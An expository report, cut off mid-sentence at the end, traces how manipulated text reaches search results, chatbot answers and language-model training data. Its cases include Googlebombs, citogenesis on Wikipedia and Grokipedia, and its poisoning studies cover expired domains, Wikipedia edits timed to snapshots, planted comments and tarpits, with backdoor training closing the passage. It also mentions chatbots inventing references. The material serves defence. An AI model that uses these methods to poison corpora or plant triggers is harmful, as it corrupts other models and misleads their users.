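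Google acted in January 2007, partly because a growing number of people were taking these results for its own opinion. According to Google (2007), a new program analysed the structure of links and usually replaced the target page with articles about the prank. Cutts, in *Detecting Googlebombs*, explains that the fix had two parts. One ran all the time and suppressed the pranks on a list. The other searched the entire index for new ones, and Google ran it only five or six times in 2008. One run failed to flag "failure", and the White House returned to the top of the results for that word. Barack Obama was taking office by then, and his page inherited the links that had been aimed at Bush. Another run detected the "failure" prank again, along with "cheerful achievement", a phrase that Obama's admirers had used in links to his page.

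Reports like these show how people manipulated a widely trusted ranking and how the search engine responded, but not how common manipulation was. Google counted fewer than a hundred well-known Googlebombs, but a prank succeeds by becoming well known, while a company that has bought its way to the top of the results has good reason to keep quiet. The AltaVista sample is better evidence of frequency because its makers drew sites at random within each level, though it covers only one index in one month.

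Google also explained that Googlebombs were very rare for common searches, and that pranksters favoured odd phrases because a lack of relevant results was part of what made Googlebombs possible. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines a data void as a search term for which the available relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Michael Golebiewski, who coined the term, worked on Microsoft's Bing search engine. Examples from Nieman Lab (2019) include the nonsense phrase "nigritude ultramarine" and "sandy hook crisis actors", a phrase from a conspiracy theory that a school shooting was staged.

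Most voids do no harm until an event sends many people searching for the same words. *Data voids*, a summary of the longer report that followed in 2019, gives breaking news and a reporter's use of an unfamiliar phrase as examples. Some manipulators then hurry to fill the void before anyone else does, while others coin the phrase themselves. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, danah boyd recalls people who built an "ecology" of material around new terms, without trying to steer readers to any one website.

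The spam-farm formula shows how much cheaper it is to manipulate a void. Suppose that links alone decide the order among pages that match a search. To overtake a page with 1,000 times the average score, a spammer needs 2,176 helper pages. Against a page with twice the average score, four are enough. If no other page matches, the spammer needs no helpers at all. Real search engines weigh many other signals, but those also compare a page with its rivals, so they have little to work with when there are none. The company selling the herbal extract is in this fortunate position, at least until somebody runs a trial. (How many chatbot errors come from data voids is a matter of dispute.)

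### Content written to rank

The Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down 'low-quality' sites* (2011) describes another kind of publisher, "content farms" such as eHow, which looked up what people were searching for and generated articles to match. These articles could be accurate, but they were written to attract visitors, and they competed with pages by people who knew the subject.

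Google responded in February 2011 with a change later known as Panda, which lowered sites that copied from others or added little of value and raised sites with original research and reporting. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) reported that the change noticeably altered the results of 11.8% of searches. Google also had a partial check from outside the algorithm, a browser tool that let users block sites they disliked. The change dealt with 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites, although it hadn't used the blocking data. Two months later, Google (2011) announced that it was starting to use some of that data in the ranking. This probably improved the results, but it also weakened the check, because agreement with users' blocks means less once the blocks help decide the ranking.

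Publishers kept trying to make their pages look better than they were. In April 2012 Google targeted pages stuffed with keywords and pages in link-trading schemes. One of its examples was an article that software had "spun", or reworded, until it was barely readable, with links to unrelated sites scattered through it. Spinning makes a copied text look original, whether or not it began as a response to Panda. Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012) gives the share of affected searches as about 3.1% in English and 5% in Polish, with a larger effect in languages with more spam. These percentages measure how much Google's results changed, so they don't include spam that the new program missed. Google kept the program's signals secret so that nobody could write pages to suit them.

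### Writing for AI answers

Publishers now also write pages in the hope that chatbots that search the web will quote or recommend them. *GEO* (2023) named this practice generative engine optimization, and its best-known claim is that its methods raise a source's visibility by up to 40%. Martinez (2026) describes the experiment behind this figure in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a critical survey of 45 studies. The experimenters gave GPT-3.5 a question and the top five Google results, rewrote one result, and measured how much of the answer drew on it, giving more weight to earlier passages. Adding quotations raised the source's share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of about 41%. Stuffing the page with keywords, an old web search tactic, lowered its share to 17.7%.

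The experiment gave the model the rewritten page directly, so it couldn't show whether a chatbot would have found the page. Martinez concludes that no technique in the 45 studies has a stable effect, over time and across platforms, on whether a page is found.

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) moved the test to real web pages in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* They invented 80 brands and published descriptions and reviews of six products for each, all with the same specifications and almost the same price. One product's text was plain, and a different optimization method rewrote the text for each of the other five. The most successful method, CORE, repeatedly revises a text based on how a model ranks it against its rivals. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok put the CORE product first for between 66% and 76% of the brands, compared with 17% by chance.

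This is a large effect for a change of wording, but the test had limits. The chatbots received the pages' addresses, so they didn't have to find the pages. Kong and colleagues had also tuned CORE's weaker texts on ChatGPT's own rankings before the test. Any two of the three chatbots agreed on the best product for only 49% to 66% of the brands. Claude, which read the same texts without web access, ranked CORE's product last on average. The method that adds statistics to a page makes the text more quotable whether or not the statistics are true. An automated check found numbers that the specifications didn't support, or even contradicted, in all 80 of that method's descriptions, which is the most important finding for verification.

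Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 158,099 chatbot answers to commercial questions over 90 days to find out which pages chatbots cite in ordinary use. Pages with a title or paragraph close in meaning to the question received more citations. Pages with a block of frequently asked questions, which marketers often recommend, also received 18% more. But this advantage disappeared when Chen and Koudas compared pages of the same website, because the blocks were more common on websites that chatbots cited often anyway.

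The resemblance to link spam is weakest at the retrieval step. Chen and Koudas sent the questions to a small ChatGPT model, recorded its searches, and found that every page it cited came from them. How often and how high a page appeared in those searches explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same site, compared with 2.8% for all the page features combined. A link spammer had one fairly stable ranking to climb, whereas ChatGPT wrote new searches for every answer, and two runs of the same question on the same day shared only 2.7% of their search terms. Success on Google didn't carry over either, since 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50. Links were associated with noticeably more citations from Gemini but hardly any more from ChatGPT. Chen and Koudas counted the links afterwards, so the citations may have attracted some of them.

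Answers about obscure subjects are still easier to manipulate. A second set of questions covered small software firms that the model behind ChatGPT had little information about. The odds that an answer named a firm were about 40 times higher when it cited a third-party page naming that firm. For large internet providers, the odds were about 4 times higher. These are correlations, but they fit what Golebiewski and boyd would predict, and a company can write pages about itself that appear to come from a third party.

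Large brands have an advantage that no link farm could provide, because a model can name them without finding them in search. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand that the question hadn't mentioned, none of the pages it cited contained the name. Some of those names may have come from pages it read but didn't cite. But the model also recommended many of the same brands without access to search, so a good share probably came from its weights.

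## Case reports from Wikipedia: claims that become their own sources

The owner of a link farm has to build all the supporting pages. A false claim on Wikipedia can win support from real newspapers, whose writers have nothing to do with the person who made it up. Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, and its volunteer editors expect a claim to carry a citation to a published source. A claim without one can acquire it in four steps:

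1. Someone adds the claim to an article and gives no source.
2. A writer in a hurry reads the article and repeats the claim in print, usually without mentioning Wikipedia.
3. An editor who wants a source for the claim finds the writer's piece and cites it.
4. Other writers see a claim with a respectable citation and repeat it, which creates more sources to cite.

Randall Munroe named this process in November 2011 in *Citogenesis*, a strip in his web comic xkcd. The word is a pun on cytogenesis, the formation of cells. In a note to the strip, Munroe mentions a respected author's popular science book that built much of its argument on bad data from Wikipedia.

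Citogenesis is a special case of circular reporting, in which a claim seems to come from several independent sources but comes from one. In 2001 Italy's military intelligence agency put out documents, later exposed as forgeries, that seemed to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. Other agencies cited them to their own governments, and the American and British governments relied partly on them when they accused Iraq. An American intelligence official later told the *Los Angeles Times* that people hadn't realised it was "the same bad information coming in different doors". France's foreign intelligence service investigated the alleged deal itself and had concluded by June 2002 that the rumours were false.

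Sometimes the person asked to confirm a claim is repeating what the claimant said. While researching the family history behind his novel *Roots* (1976), Alex Haley told a group of Gambian experts about his ancestor Kunta Kinte, and they looked for an oral historian who could confirm the story. The man Haley eventually met told a very similar one. He turned out not to be a trained oral historian, and he was repeating what Haley had told the experts. He was in much the same position as a chatbot that learned about the herbal extract from the company's own pages.

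### Three false facts

In July 2008, as a private joke, a seventeen-year-old New Yorker named Dylan Breves added to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, that the animal was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. He and his brother had seen coatis at the Iguaçu Falls in Brazil and mistaken them for aardvarks. Nobody had used the phrase online before, but a year later he found it on hundreds of websites. In June 2010, several British newspapers, including the *Independent* and the *Daily Express*, used it in reports about exotic animals living wild in Britain, and Wikipedia's article came to cite a newspaper as the source for the name. The name also appeared in books from the university presses of Chicago and Cambridge. Eric Randall exposed the joke in the *New Yorker* in May 2014, almost six years after the edit.

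Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, a German politician, has ten first names. On the evening of Sunday 8 February 2009, the day before he officially became economy minister, an anonymous prankster added an eleventh, "Wilhelm", to his Wikipedia entry. The Local's *Wikipedia prankster dupes German media* recounts that the tabloid *Bild* printed the longer name on Monday's front page. Dozens of other outlets repeated it within hours, according to The Irish Times' *German political names take long and short routes to power*.

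A Wikipedia editor then removed "Wilhelm" and asked for proof. According to Slashdot's *False Fact On Wikipedia Proves Itself*, a reader-submitted summary, the proof was a *Spiegel Online* article that quoted the minister giving his full name. The quotation may have been real, but the writer seems to have looked up the name on Wikipedia. Techdirt's *Wikipedia's Circular Logic Pops Up Again* (2009) reports that "Wilhelm" went back into the entry with a press story as its source. This loop lasted only a few days. The prankster explained the joke on a media blog on Tuesday, and the entry was correct again by Thursday. *Spiegel Online* admitted that its writer had checked the name only on Wikipedia, even though the news agency DPA had sent the correct name.

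Mundane errors can last longer. In 2009, Wikipedia's article on the Casio F-91W, a digital watch, began giving its release year as 1991, and a BBC article repeated the error in 2011. Primary sources repeatedly confirmed that the year was 1989, but editors struggled to correct the date because the BBC counted as a reliable publication. They succeeded only after the television station KSNV reported the mistake in 2019 as an example of citogenesis, which gave them a source to cite.

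These incidents show that the loop happens and can last for a decade. As with the Googlebombs, we can't use them to estimate how often it happens, because we only know about the cases that somebody caught.

### Counting roots instead of reports

A reader can detect circular reporting by drawing the reports as a graph, with a dot for each report and an arrow from it to wherever it got the claim. Following the arrows leads to a root source, a dot with no outgoing arrow, where the claim first entered the record. The reader then counts the root sources and asks whether each was in a position to know if the claim was true.

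The Slashdot summary lists five German outlets that printed "Wilhelm": *Spiegel Online*, *Bild*, heute.de, *taz* and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. All five reports trace back to the Wikipedia edit of 8 February, even if some of the outlets copied from each other. DPA's report can't have come from that edit, because it had the correct name. So although five reports out of six support "Wilhelm", they rest on a single source, an anonymous prankster, who is contradicted by a news agency.

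If five outlets had each checked the name independently, and each was as accurate as the example verifier with a likelihood ratio of 19, their agreement would multiply the odds on "Wilhelm" by $19^5$, or about 2.5 million. Five reports that copied the same edit provide no more evidence than the edit itself.

Each saved version of the Wikipedia entry gets its own dot, which removes the apparent circle of arrows created when Wikipedia cites *Spiegel Online*. A report can draw only on earlier material, so the restored entry points to *Spiegel Online*, which points to the earlier version of the entry, which points to the prankster.

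It is harder to tell whether a journalist checked the claim independently. A journalist who read the name on Wikipedia and then called the minister's office would have added a second, very good root. The *Spiegel Online* article appeared to have such a root because it quoted the minister himself, so even a careful reader could have wrongly counted two.

Reports often don't name their sources, but shared errors can reveal them. Two journalists might independently get a name wrong, but they are unlikely to both invent "Wilhelm". *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) applies this reasoning to misprints in scientific references. If $T$ citations of a paper contain misprints, but only $D$ of those misprints are distinct, then about $T - D$ of the citers copied theirs. With 50 misprinted citations and 10 distinct misprints, for example, about 40 were copied. Using a model of how misprints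 spread, the paper estimates that scientists copy about 70–90% of citations from other papers' reference lists. They may still have read the papers whose references they copied.

The method works only when the sources contain mistakes to compare. Five newspapers that agree on the correct name may also have copied it from one another, but we couldn't tell from the name.

### Why weights have no edit history

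Under Wikipedia's sourcing policy, editors should not cite Wikipedia itself, sites that copy it, or publications that rely on it for the claim in question. The rule is sound, but editors can apply it to a newspaper article only if they know where the newspaper got its information, and newspapers seldom disclose that they used Wikipedia.

The edit history is more useful because it normally keeps every saved version of an article, with the time of each change and the account or address that made it. In 2023 the linguist Ben Zimmer used one to trace "fluffle", supposedly a Canadian word for a group of rabbits, to an edit from 2007. The word had disappeared from the article in 2010 and returned in 2015 with a source dated 2011. Anyone can compare the dates this way, and a source newer than the claim it supports is a warning sign.

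A language model's weights contain nothing like this. At each step of training, the program takes a batch of documents, calculates how each one would change the weights, and applies the combined change:

$$\theta_{s+1} = \theta_s - \eta \sum_{d \in B_s} g_d$$

$\theta_s$ stands for the weights at step $s$, $B_s$ is the batch, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. The gradient $g_d$ points in the direction that makes document $d$ less probable fastest, so the minus sign means that document $d$ pushes the weights towards making it more probable. Only the new weights carry over to the next step, and nobody can recover each document's contribution from them, just as nobody can tell from the number 12 whether someone added 5 and 7 or 4 and 8. A developer can log which documents went into which batch, but the log won't show which of them a particular answer depends on. Researchers can approximate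 this, but doing so takes a lot of computation.

The sum also counts reports instead of roots, so five newspapers that each wrote their own article about Guttenberg would contribute five terms, and the corrections would add more. A model trained today has probably seen the Brazilian aardvark described as a hoax many times, so famous cases like this one are poor tests of whether models repeat Wikipedia's errors. The dangerous errors are the ones nobody has exposed. Such an error can be copied even if it is on Wikipedia only briefly, provided an editor times it to when the site's text is saved for reuse.

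### Articles written by language models

Language models learn from Wikipedia, and some people use them to write it. Researchers at Princeton University estimated that editors had used AI to write about 5% of 3,000 English articles created in August 2024. Some of these were harmless, while others promoted businesses or political interests. If a model generates a false sentence from its weights and an editor pastes it into an article, a later model may learn it from that article. The edit history will show which account added the sentence but not where the model got it, and the editor probably won't know the source.

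English Wikipedia's editors have become stricter about AI-written text. In August 2025 they adopted a policy that lets them nominate suspected AI-written articles for speedy deletion, without the usual discussion. In March 2026 they banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, except to copyedit one's own text or translate from another language's Wikipedia. To help enforce these rules, the site uses a filter, introduced in December 2025, that checks for signs of AI-written text. In September 2026 it added another for citations that may have come from a chatbot, and began warning people who paste in text that still carries a chatbot's metadata. These tools catch careless editors most easily, since someone who strips out the metadata and rewords the text leaves much less to detect.

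Citations are supposed to let readers check claims, but language models often invent sources. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a paper about checking scientific manuscripts, quotes a test in which 13 models invented between 14% and 95% of their references. It warns that invented references can pass from one AI-assisted paper to another without any person checking them. A journal article has already cited the fake disease bixonimania. Human authors don't set a high standard either, since a review of 15 studies quoted in the same paper found errors in 14.5% of quotations from other scientific works. Most of these errors were serious enough that the source didn't support the statement.

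### An encyclopedia by a chatbot

Elon Musk launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written largely by his company's chatbot Grok, on 27 October 2025. He had criticised Wikipedia as biased, but Paoli (2025) reported the next day, in *Elon Musk's 'Grokipedia' cites Wikipedia as a source*, that the new site used Wikipedia's material. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared the two encyclopedias in full. Grokipedia began with 885,279 entries, and those that carried Wikipedia's licence were on average 90% similar to the originals. The two encyclopedias also shared 57 of their 100 most-cited websites. A claim that appears in both therefore often comes from a single source.

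Where Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia, its sources tend to be worse. *What did Elon change?* found that it relied on a smaller share of reliable sources and a larger share of unreliable ones, including 42 citations of the neo-Nazi site Stormfront. That paper's full comparison also found that Grokipedia relied more on academic sources than Wikipedia did, but *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found the opposite in 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles, and again in 200 pairs on core topics collected in September 2026. The papers used different samples and may have sorted the sources differently. Both papers found that Grokipedia cites proportionally less journalism.

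Some of Grokipedia's citations can't support the claims attached to them. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's page on the singer Feist copied Wikipedia's, except for an added line saying that her father had died in May 2021. The line cited a 2017 article.

Readers can suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects. Grok also proposes its own changes, which made up more than three-quarters of all proposals by early 2026, according to the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The same model was writing the claim, proposing the correction and approving it. In late April the site stopped reviewing readers' suggestions, and updates resumed only in September.

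Other companies' chatbots have used Grokipedia as a source. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* excerpts a January 2026 report by The Verge. Ahrefs, a search marketing firm, had given ChatGPT 13.6 million prompts, and more than 263,000 of the answers, or 1.9%, referred to Grokipedia. English Wikipedia appeared in 2.9 million, or 21%. Google's AI products, Perplexity and Microsoft's chatbot had also begun to cite Grokipedia. The prompts aren't a sample of what people ask, and an answer that cites Grokipedia isn't necessarily wrong.

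The chatbots seemed to cite Grokipedia mostly when answering niche or obscure questions, where a reader is least likely to find another source. An analyst at another marketing firm, BrightEdge, told The Verge that Google's AI summaries usually cited it alongside several other sources, while ChatGPT often listed it among its first sources.

In early February 2026, Grokipedia fell sharply in Google's search results and AI answers, so the January figures may overstate its later influence. The fall would not have removed any Grokipedia pages that developers had already copied into a training corpus.

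## Measurements of how planted text enters training data

A false sentence on Wikipedia can affect a model's weights only if it is on the page when somebody copies the site and the copy gets through the developer's filters. Poisoning researchers used to assume that an attacker could put material into a corpus, and study the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an attacker could get material in.

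### Buying addresses that a dataset still lists

Datasets for training image models often list each picture's web address and caption instead of including the picture, because storing hundreds of millions of pictures is expensive and raises copyright problems. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million. Developers download the pictures themselves and get whatever is at each address that day. If a site's owner has let its domain name lapse, anybody can buy the name and put up a different picture, which the dataset will still pair with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maker and the developer see different things at the same address.

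"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports a 2022 check of every domain name in ten datasets distributed as lists of image URLs. In LAION-400M, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. Someone who bought the domains with the most images per dollar first could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images, for at most $60 a year. Older lists had a larger share of images on expired domains, but new lists were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it.

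This attack can only affect people who have not yet downloaded the pictures. To measure how often people still download them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and answered every request for a picture with an error message. They counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the listed pictures on those domains and if those pictures made up at least half of its requests there, which was meant to exclude ordinary web crawlers. They found more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

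The researchers altered their own copy of LAION-400M to test the effect of poisoned pictures. They chose ten pictures and a wrong label for each, such as "apple". For each label, they found 1,000 pictures that had the word in their captions and were hosted at web addresses for sale, and replaced them all with the chosen picture. A model trained on the altered data gave six of the ten pictures the wrong label chosen for them. In a second test, a filter for sexual content flagged 90% of the harmless pictures they had targeted.

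Six out of ten in a single training run is a rough figure. The small share of planted data stands out, since 1,000 pictures are 0.00025% of the dataset. They were probably also almost all the training data on that particular picture, much as the company's pages are almost everything written about the herbal extract.

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already carried out this attack by looking for domains that had changed both their owner and their pictures. They found one such domain in a dataset of 3.3 million pictures whose originals they had kept. Its new owner was a domain-name speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They also checked a few thousand domains in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious. This search could only have found attacks that used resold domains.

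### Editing Wikipedia just before the copy

Common Crawl and Wikipedia distribute the text itself, so buying an old domain does not change what is already in their archives. Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because it asks developers to use periodic snapshots instead of crawling the site. A snapshot keeps whatever text was on a page when the page was copied, even if an editor removed that text ten minutes later. In 2022 the copying program went through articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour.

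"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates that 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia would get into a snapshot of the site. An edit gets in if it is made before the snapshot program copies the article and nobody undoes it before then. The estimate combines the times at which the program copies articles with how long editors took to undo bad changes, measured from 18 months of edit history. About 32% of these corrections came more than an hour after the edit. The study made no edits to Wikipedia.

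The paper describes this figure as the share of articles that an attacker could have poisoned, but nobody could have made millions of edits in one day without Wikipedia blocking the accounts. The figure is better read as the chance that one well-timed edit to a typical article ends up in the copy of Wikipedia. It may be too low for an attacker who tries the same article more than once. In other languages the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Multilingual models also tend to depend more heavily on Wikipedia.

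The estimate covers only edits that somebody noticed and undid. The wrong release year for the Casio watch stood for about ten years, so it would have entered every snapshot taken in that period without anyone having to time the edit.

### Hashes, delays and their costs

Developers can fully prevent split-view poisoning by checking cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. If the makers of a dataset publish the hash of each picture, developers can discard every download that doesn't match. But they will also discard pictures that a website has merely resized or compressed. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million still matched their hashes, so a developer who checked them would have kept only a third of the data. Looser codes that ignore resizing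 would keep more pictures, but an attacker can craft a picture that matches them.

Six of the datasets have since published hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added a hash-checking option to the program used for about three-quarters of the downloads. Checking remains voluntary. According to Carlini and colleagues, the makers of LAION-400M left the hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

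"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" proposed two changes to how Wikipedia is copied. The first was to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so a bad edit made at a random moment would miss the snapshot about 90% of the time. The second was to hold each copy back for a day, then apply the corrections that trusted editors had made in the meantime. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would remove four-fifths of the bad edits that last more than five minutes. However, the text would be slightly older, and somebody would have to decide which editors to trust. Little-read articles would benefit least, because bad edits last longest there.

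The Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records a decision in January 2026 to cut the snapshots from two a month to one and to publish files from a new export process. The stated reason was that the new files are more stable, with no mention of poisoning. Researchers at Wikimedia had acknowledged the problem, but neither change seems to have been a direct response to it. The *Wikimedia Downloads* page now marks the older text files as deprecated, so the timings from 2022 describe a process that is being phased out. A monthly schedule gives an attacker fewer chances, but a false sentence that gets in will stay in the newest snapshot for longer.

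Neither defense works for the web as a whole, which has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editors to review it. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could accept only what many websites agree on. An attacker would then have to plant the text on more websites, or plant a false claim that newspapers repeat unprompted, as in citogenesis.

### Comments under other people's articles

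Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. Most of the rest are ordinary web pages, and some of those let strangers write on them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a corpus. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the comment has passed the stage before:

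$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page takes comments}) \times P(\text{comment extracted}) \times P(\text{page kept})$$

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive for comment sections. They replaced real comments in their stored copies with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and posted nothing on live sites. They then ran the pages through the public tools used for Olmo 3. The table shows what happened to 100,000 pages during this process.

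| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The comment survives when a program extracts the page's text | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the tests for English | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page scores high enough for quality | 47.1% | 134 |

The last three stages together let through 5.5%, and the whole chain about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues point out that this is more than Wikipedia's share of the corpus. The comparison is loose because it sets crawled pages against finished documents and assumes that someone has commented on every page that allows comments.

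Other researchers' experiments, covered in the next section, suggest that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider that many attempts feasible with automated posting.

That number includes pages that turn out to have no comments. Counting only pages with comments, the same arithmetic gives about 6,300. Other factors raise the number. In a larger count by Graf and colleagues, only 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account. Spam filters and moderators also delete many comments, and a stored copy of a page can't show these deletions. A comment that stays up is collected only if a crawler revisits the page after it is posted. The study didn't measure these losses on live sites, so 0.13% is probably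 too high for a real campaign that picks its pages at random.

The wording of the comment made little difference to whether it passed the filters. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time, against 7.2% for the same kind of page with its original comments. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds to suit the filters, survival barely improved. The filters score the page as a whole, so whether a comment passes depends mostly on the article above it. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. Pages with planted comments also don't seem to stand out at the first filter. It kept 28.8% of them, while Ettinger and colleagues report that rules of this kind removed 76% of the web pages in the pool for Olmo 3, leaving 24%.

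Advertisers can pay to appear on thousands of other people's pages, but Common Crawl saves each page as the server sends it, before the scripts that fetch advertisements have run. Among more than a million advertising slots in the archive, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. Graf and colleagues then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the scripts. Three-quarters of the slots now held a separate frame, whose contents don't become part of the page's text. The few slots with readable text held Google's suggested topics or stray computer code. Because the probability at this stage is zero, the product of the three probabilities is also zero. The test left out sponsored articles, which sites publish as ordinary text and which the seller of the herbal extract can also buy.

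Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text survives this by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite each paragraph. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of 300 documents. A nonsense word used as a backdoor trigger survived in 6.7%, and strings of random characters in 1.2%. Rewriting is therefore a fair defence against crude backdoors but a poor one against planted beliefs, because a good paraphrase keeps the claims in the original.

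Graf and colleagues recommend that developers filter comments separately from the articles they accompany, and treat pages with open comment forms as riskier. Dropping all comments would be simpler, but it would also remove corrections, such as a pharmacist's comment that no trial supports the extract an article describes.

### What the planted text did to small models

The same researchers trained language models of five sizes on web text from Dolma 3 with planted text added. The planted text consisted of 40 questions and answers that favoured one name over another: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They gave each model new statements in favour of the preferred name and counted how often it assigned them a higher probability than the same statements with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted text did so 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows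 how many percentage points the planted text added when it made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

| Model size (weights) | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

Pretraining left about the same bias in every model. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples, none of them about the planted claims, then removed more of the bias from the larger models. These results come from text formatted as a chat between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. Without the user and assistant labels, the text looked more like a normal comment, and the effect after fine-tuning was +0.1 points in the second-largest model and −0.3 in the largest.

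This is mildly reassuring, but the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and the trend across the five sizes isn't smooth. Boeing and Airbus were also unusually well protected subjects, because training data contains a great deal about them from other writers.

At a hundredth of that dose, the bias after pretraining grew with model size, from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The larger models trained on proportionally more text, so at the same percentage, the largest model's training data contained 20 times as much planted text as the smallest's. This fits the idea that the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the corpus.

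If the effect of planted text depends on its share of the training data, comments can't realistically supply enough of it. Olmo 3 trained on more than 5 trillion tokens. Even the lowest dose in the experiment, 0.001%, would come to 50 million tokens, or about a million surviving comments. If 0.13% of attempted pages yielded a surviving comment, that would require trying some 750 million pages. A campaign that placed 250 comments would supply roughly 12,500 tokens. The study's training runs therefore used far more planted text, relative to the rest of the data, than the campaign it describes could deliver to a full-sized corpus.

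### Planted text in real archives

Carlini and colleagues found no real attacks, and Graf and colleagues used simulated ones. Since then, planted text has turned up in public archives, much of it from website owners who resent AI crawlers. Some run "tarpits", programs that trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. Others send crawlers to a service called Poison Fountain, which supplies readable text and code with deliberate mistakes. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked eight web addresses that Reddit users had named as sources of such material. Common Crawl had stored 564 different documents from three of them in the first half of 2026. A tarpit called Nepenthes supplied 495 of these, and Poison Fountain supplied 14.

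One Nepenthes page from 2025 had also reached FineWeb, a large public corpus built from Common Crawl. Zhang and colleagues searched the parts of FineWeb that came from two crawls, which had captured 36 Nepenthes pages. When they ran archived Nepenthes pages through a reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, 3.0% survived, so they would have expected to find about one. A single page can't confirm that rate, but it is some evidence that the simulated filtering resembles FineWeb's actual filtering. The page was gibberish meant to waste a crawler's time, and they didn't train any models to see what such text does.

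They also ran fresh output from the tools through several public sets of filters. Poison Fountain's code passed the filters for one code corpus 93.6% of the time, nearly as often as real code from GitHub (95.0%). By a human count, filtering barely lowered the share of code documents with defects, from 66.5% to 65.2%. Layout often determined whether text passed. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt one blogger's tarpit, and 91.9% of its pages passed FineWeb's filters. When they removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, only 16.4% passed.

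Language models may not be able to replace human annotators in finding the errors. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as their annotators. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators scored 0.92 among themselves, while the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.16 to 0.57.

Leading laboratories don't publish what their crawlers collect or how they filter it. They may strip out comments or block known tarpits, which would make the public estimates too high. They may also crawl pages that Common Crawl misses. Public filters are a poor guide to the laboratories' own filters because their results vary so widely. Poison Fountain's text survived 0.1% of the time under one set of filters, 13.0% under FineWeb's and 50.8% under a third.

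## Training experiments: how much false text changes a model

Planted text that gets past a developer's filters may still not change what the model does. Researchers test how much text is needed by adding some of their own to a corpus, training a model on it, and comparing that model with one that never saw the planted text. In the largest such experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, which is a behavior triggered by a specific input. The amount needed to plant a false belief is harder to state, because it seems to depend on how much true text exists about the same subject.

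### Gibberish after a trigger

Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The researchers trained models of each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for making the best use of a computing budget. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half or twice as much text. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions in each corpus and ran each combination three times.

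A planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text. Then came a trigger phrase, followed by several hundred random tokens. The aim was a model that wrote normally until it met the trigger and then produced gibberish. To measure this, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which for a passage of $T$ tokens is

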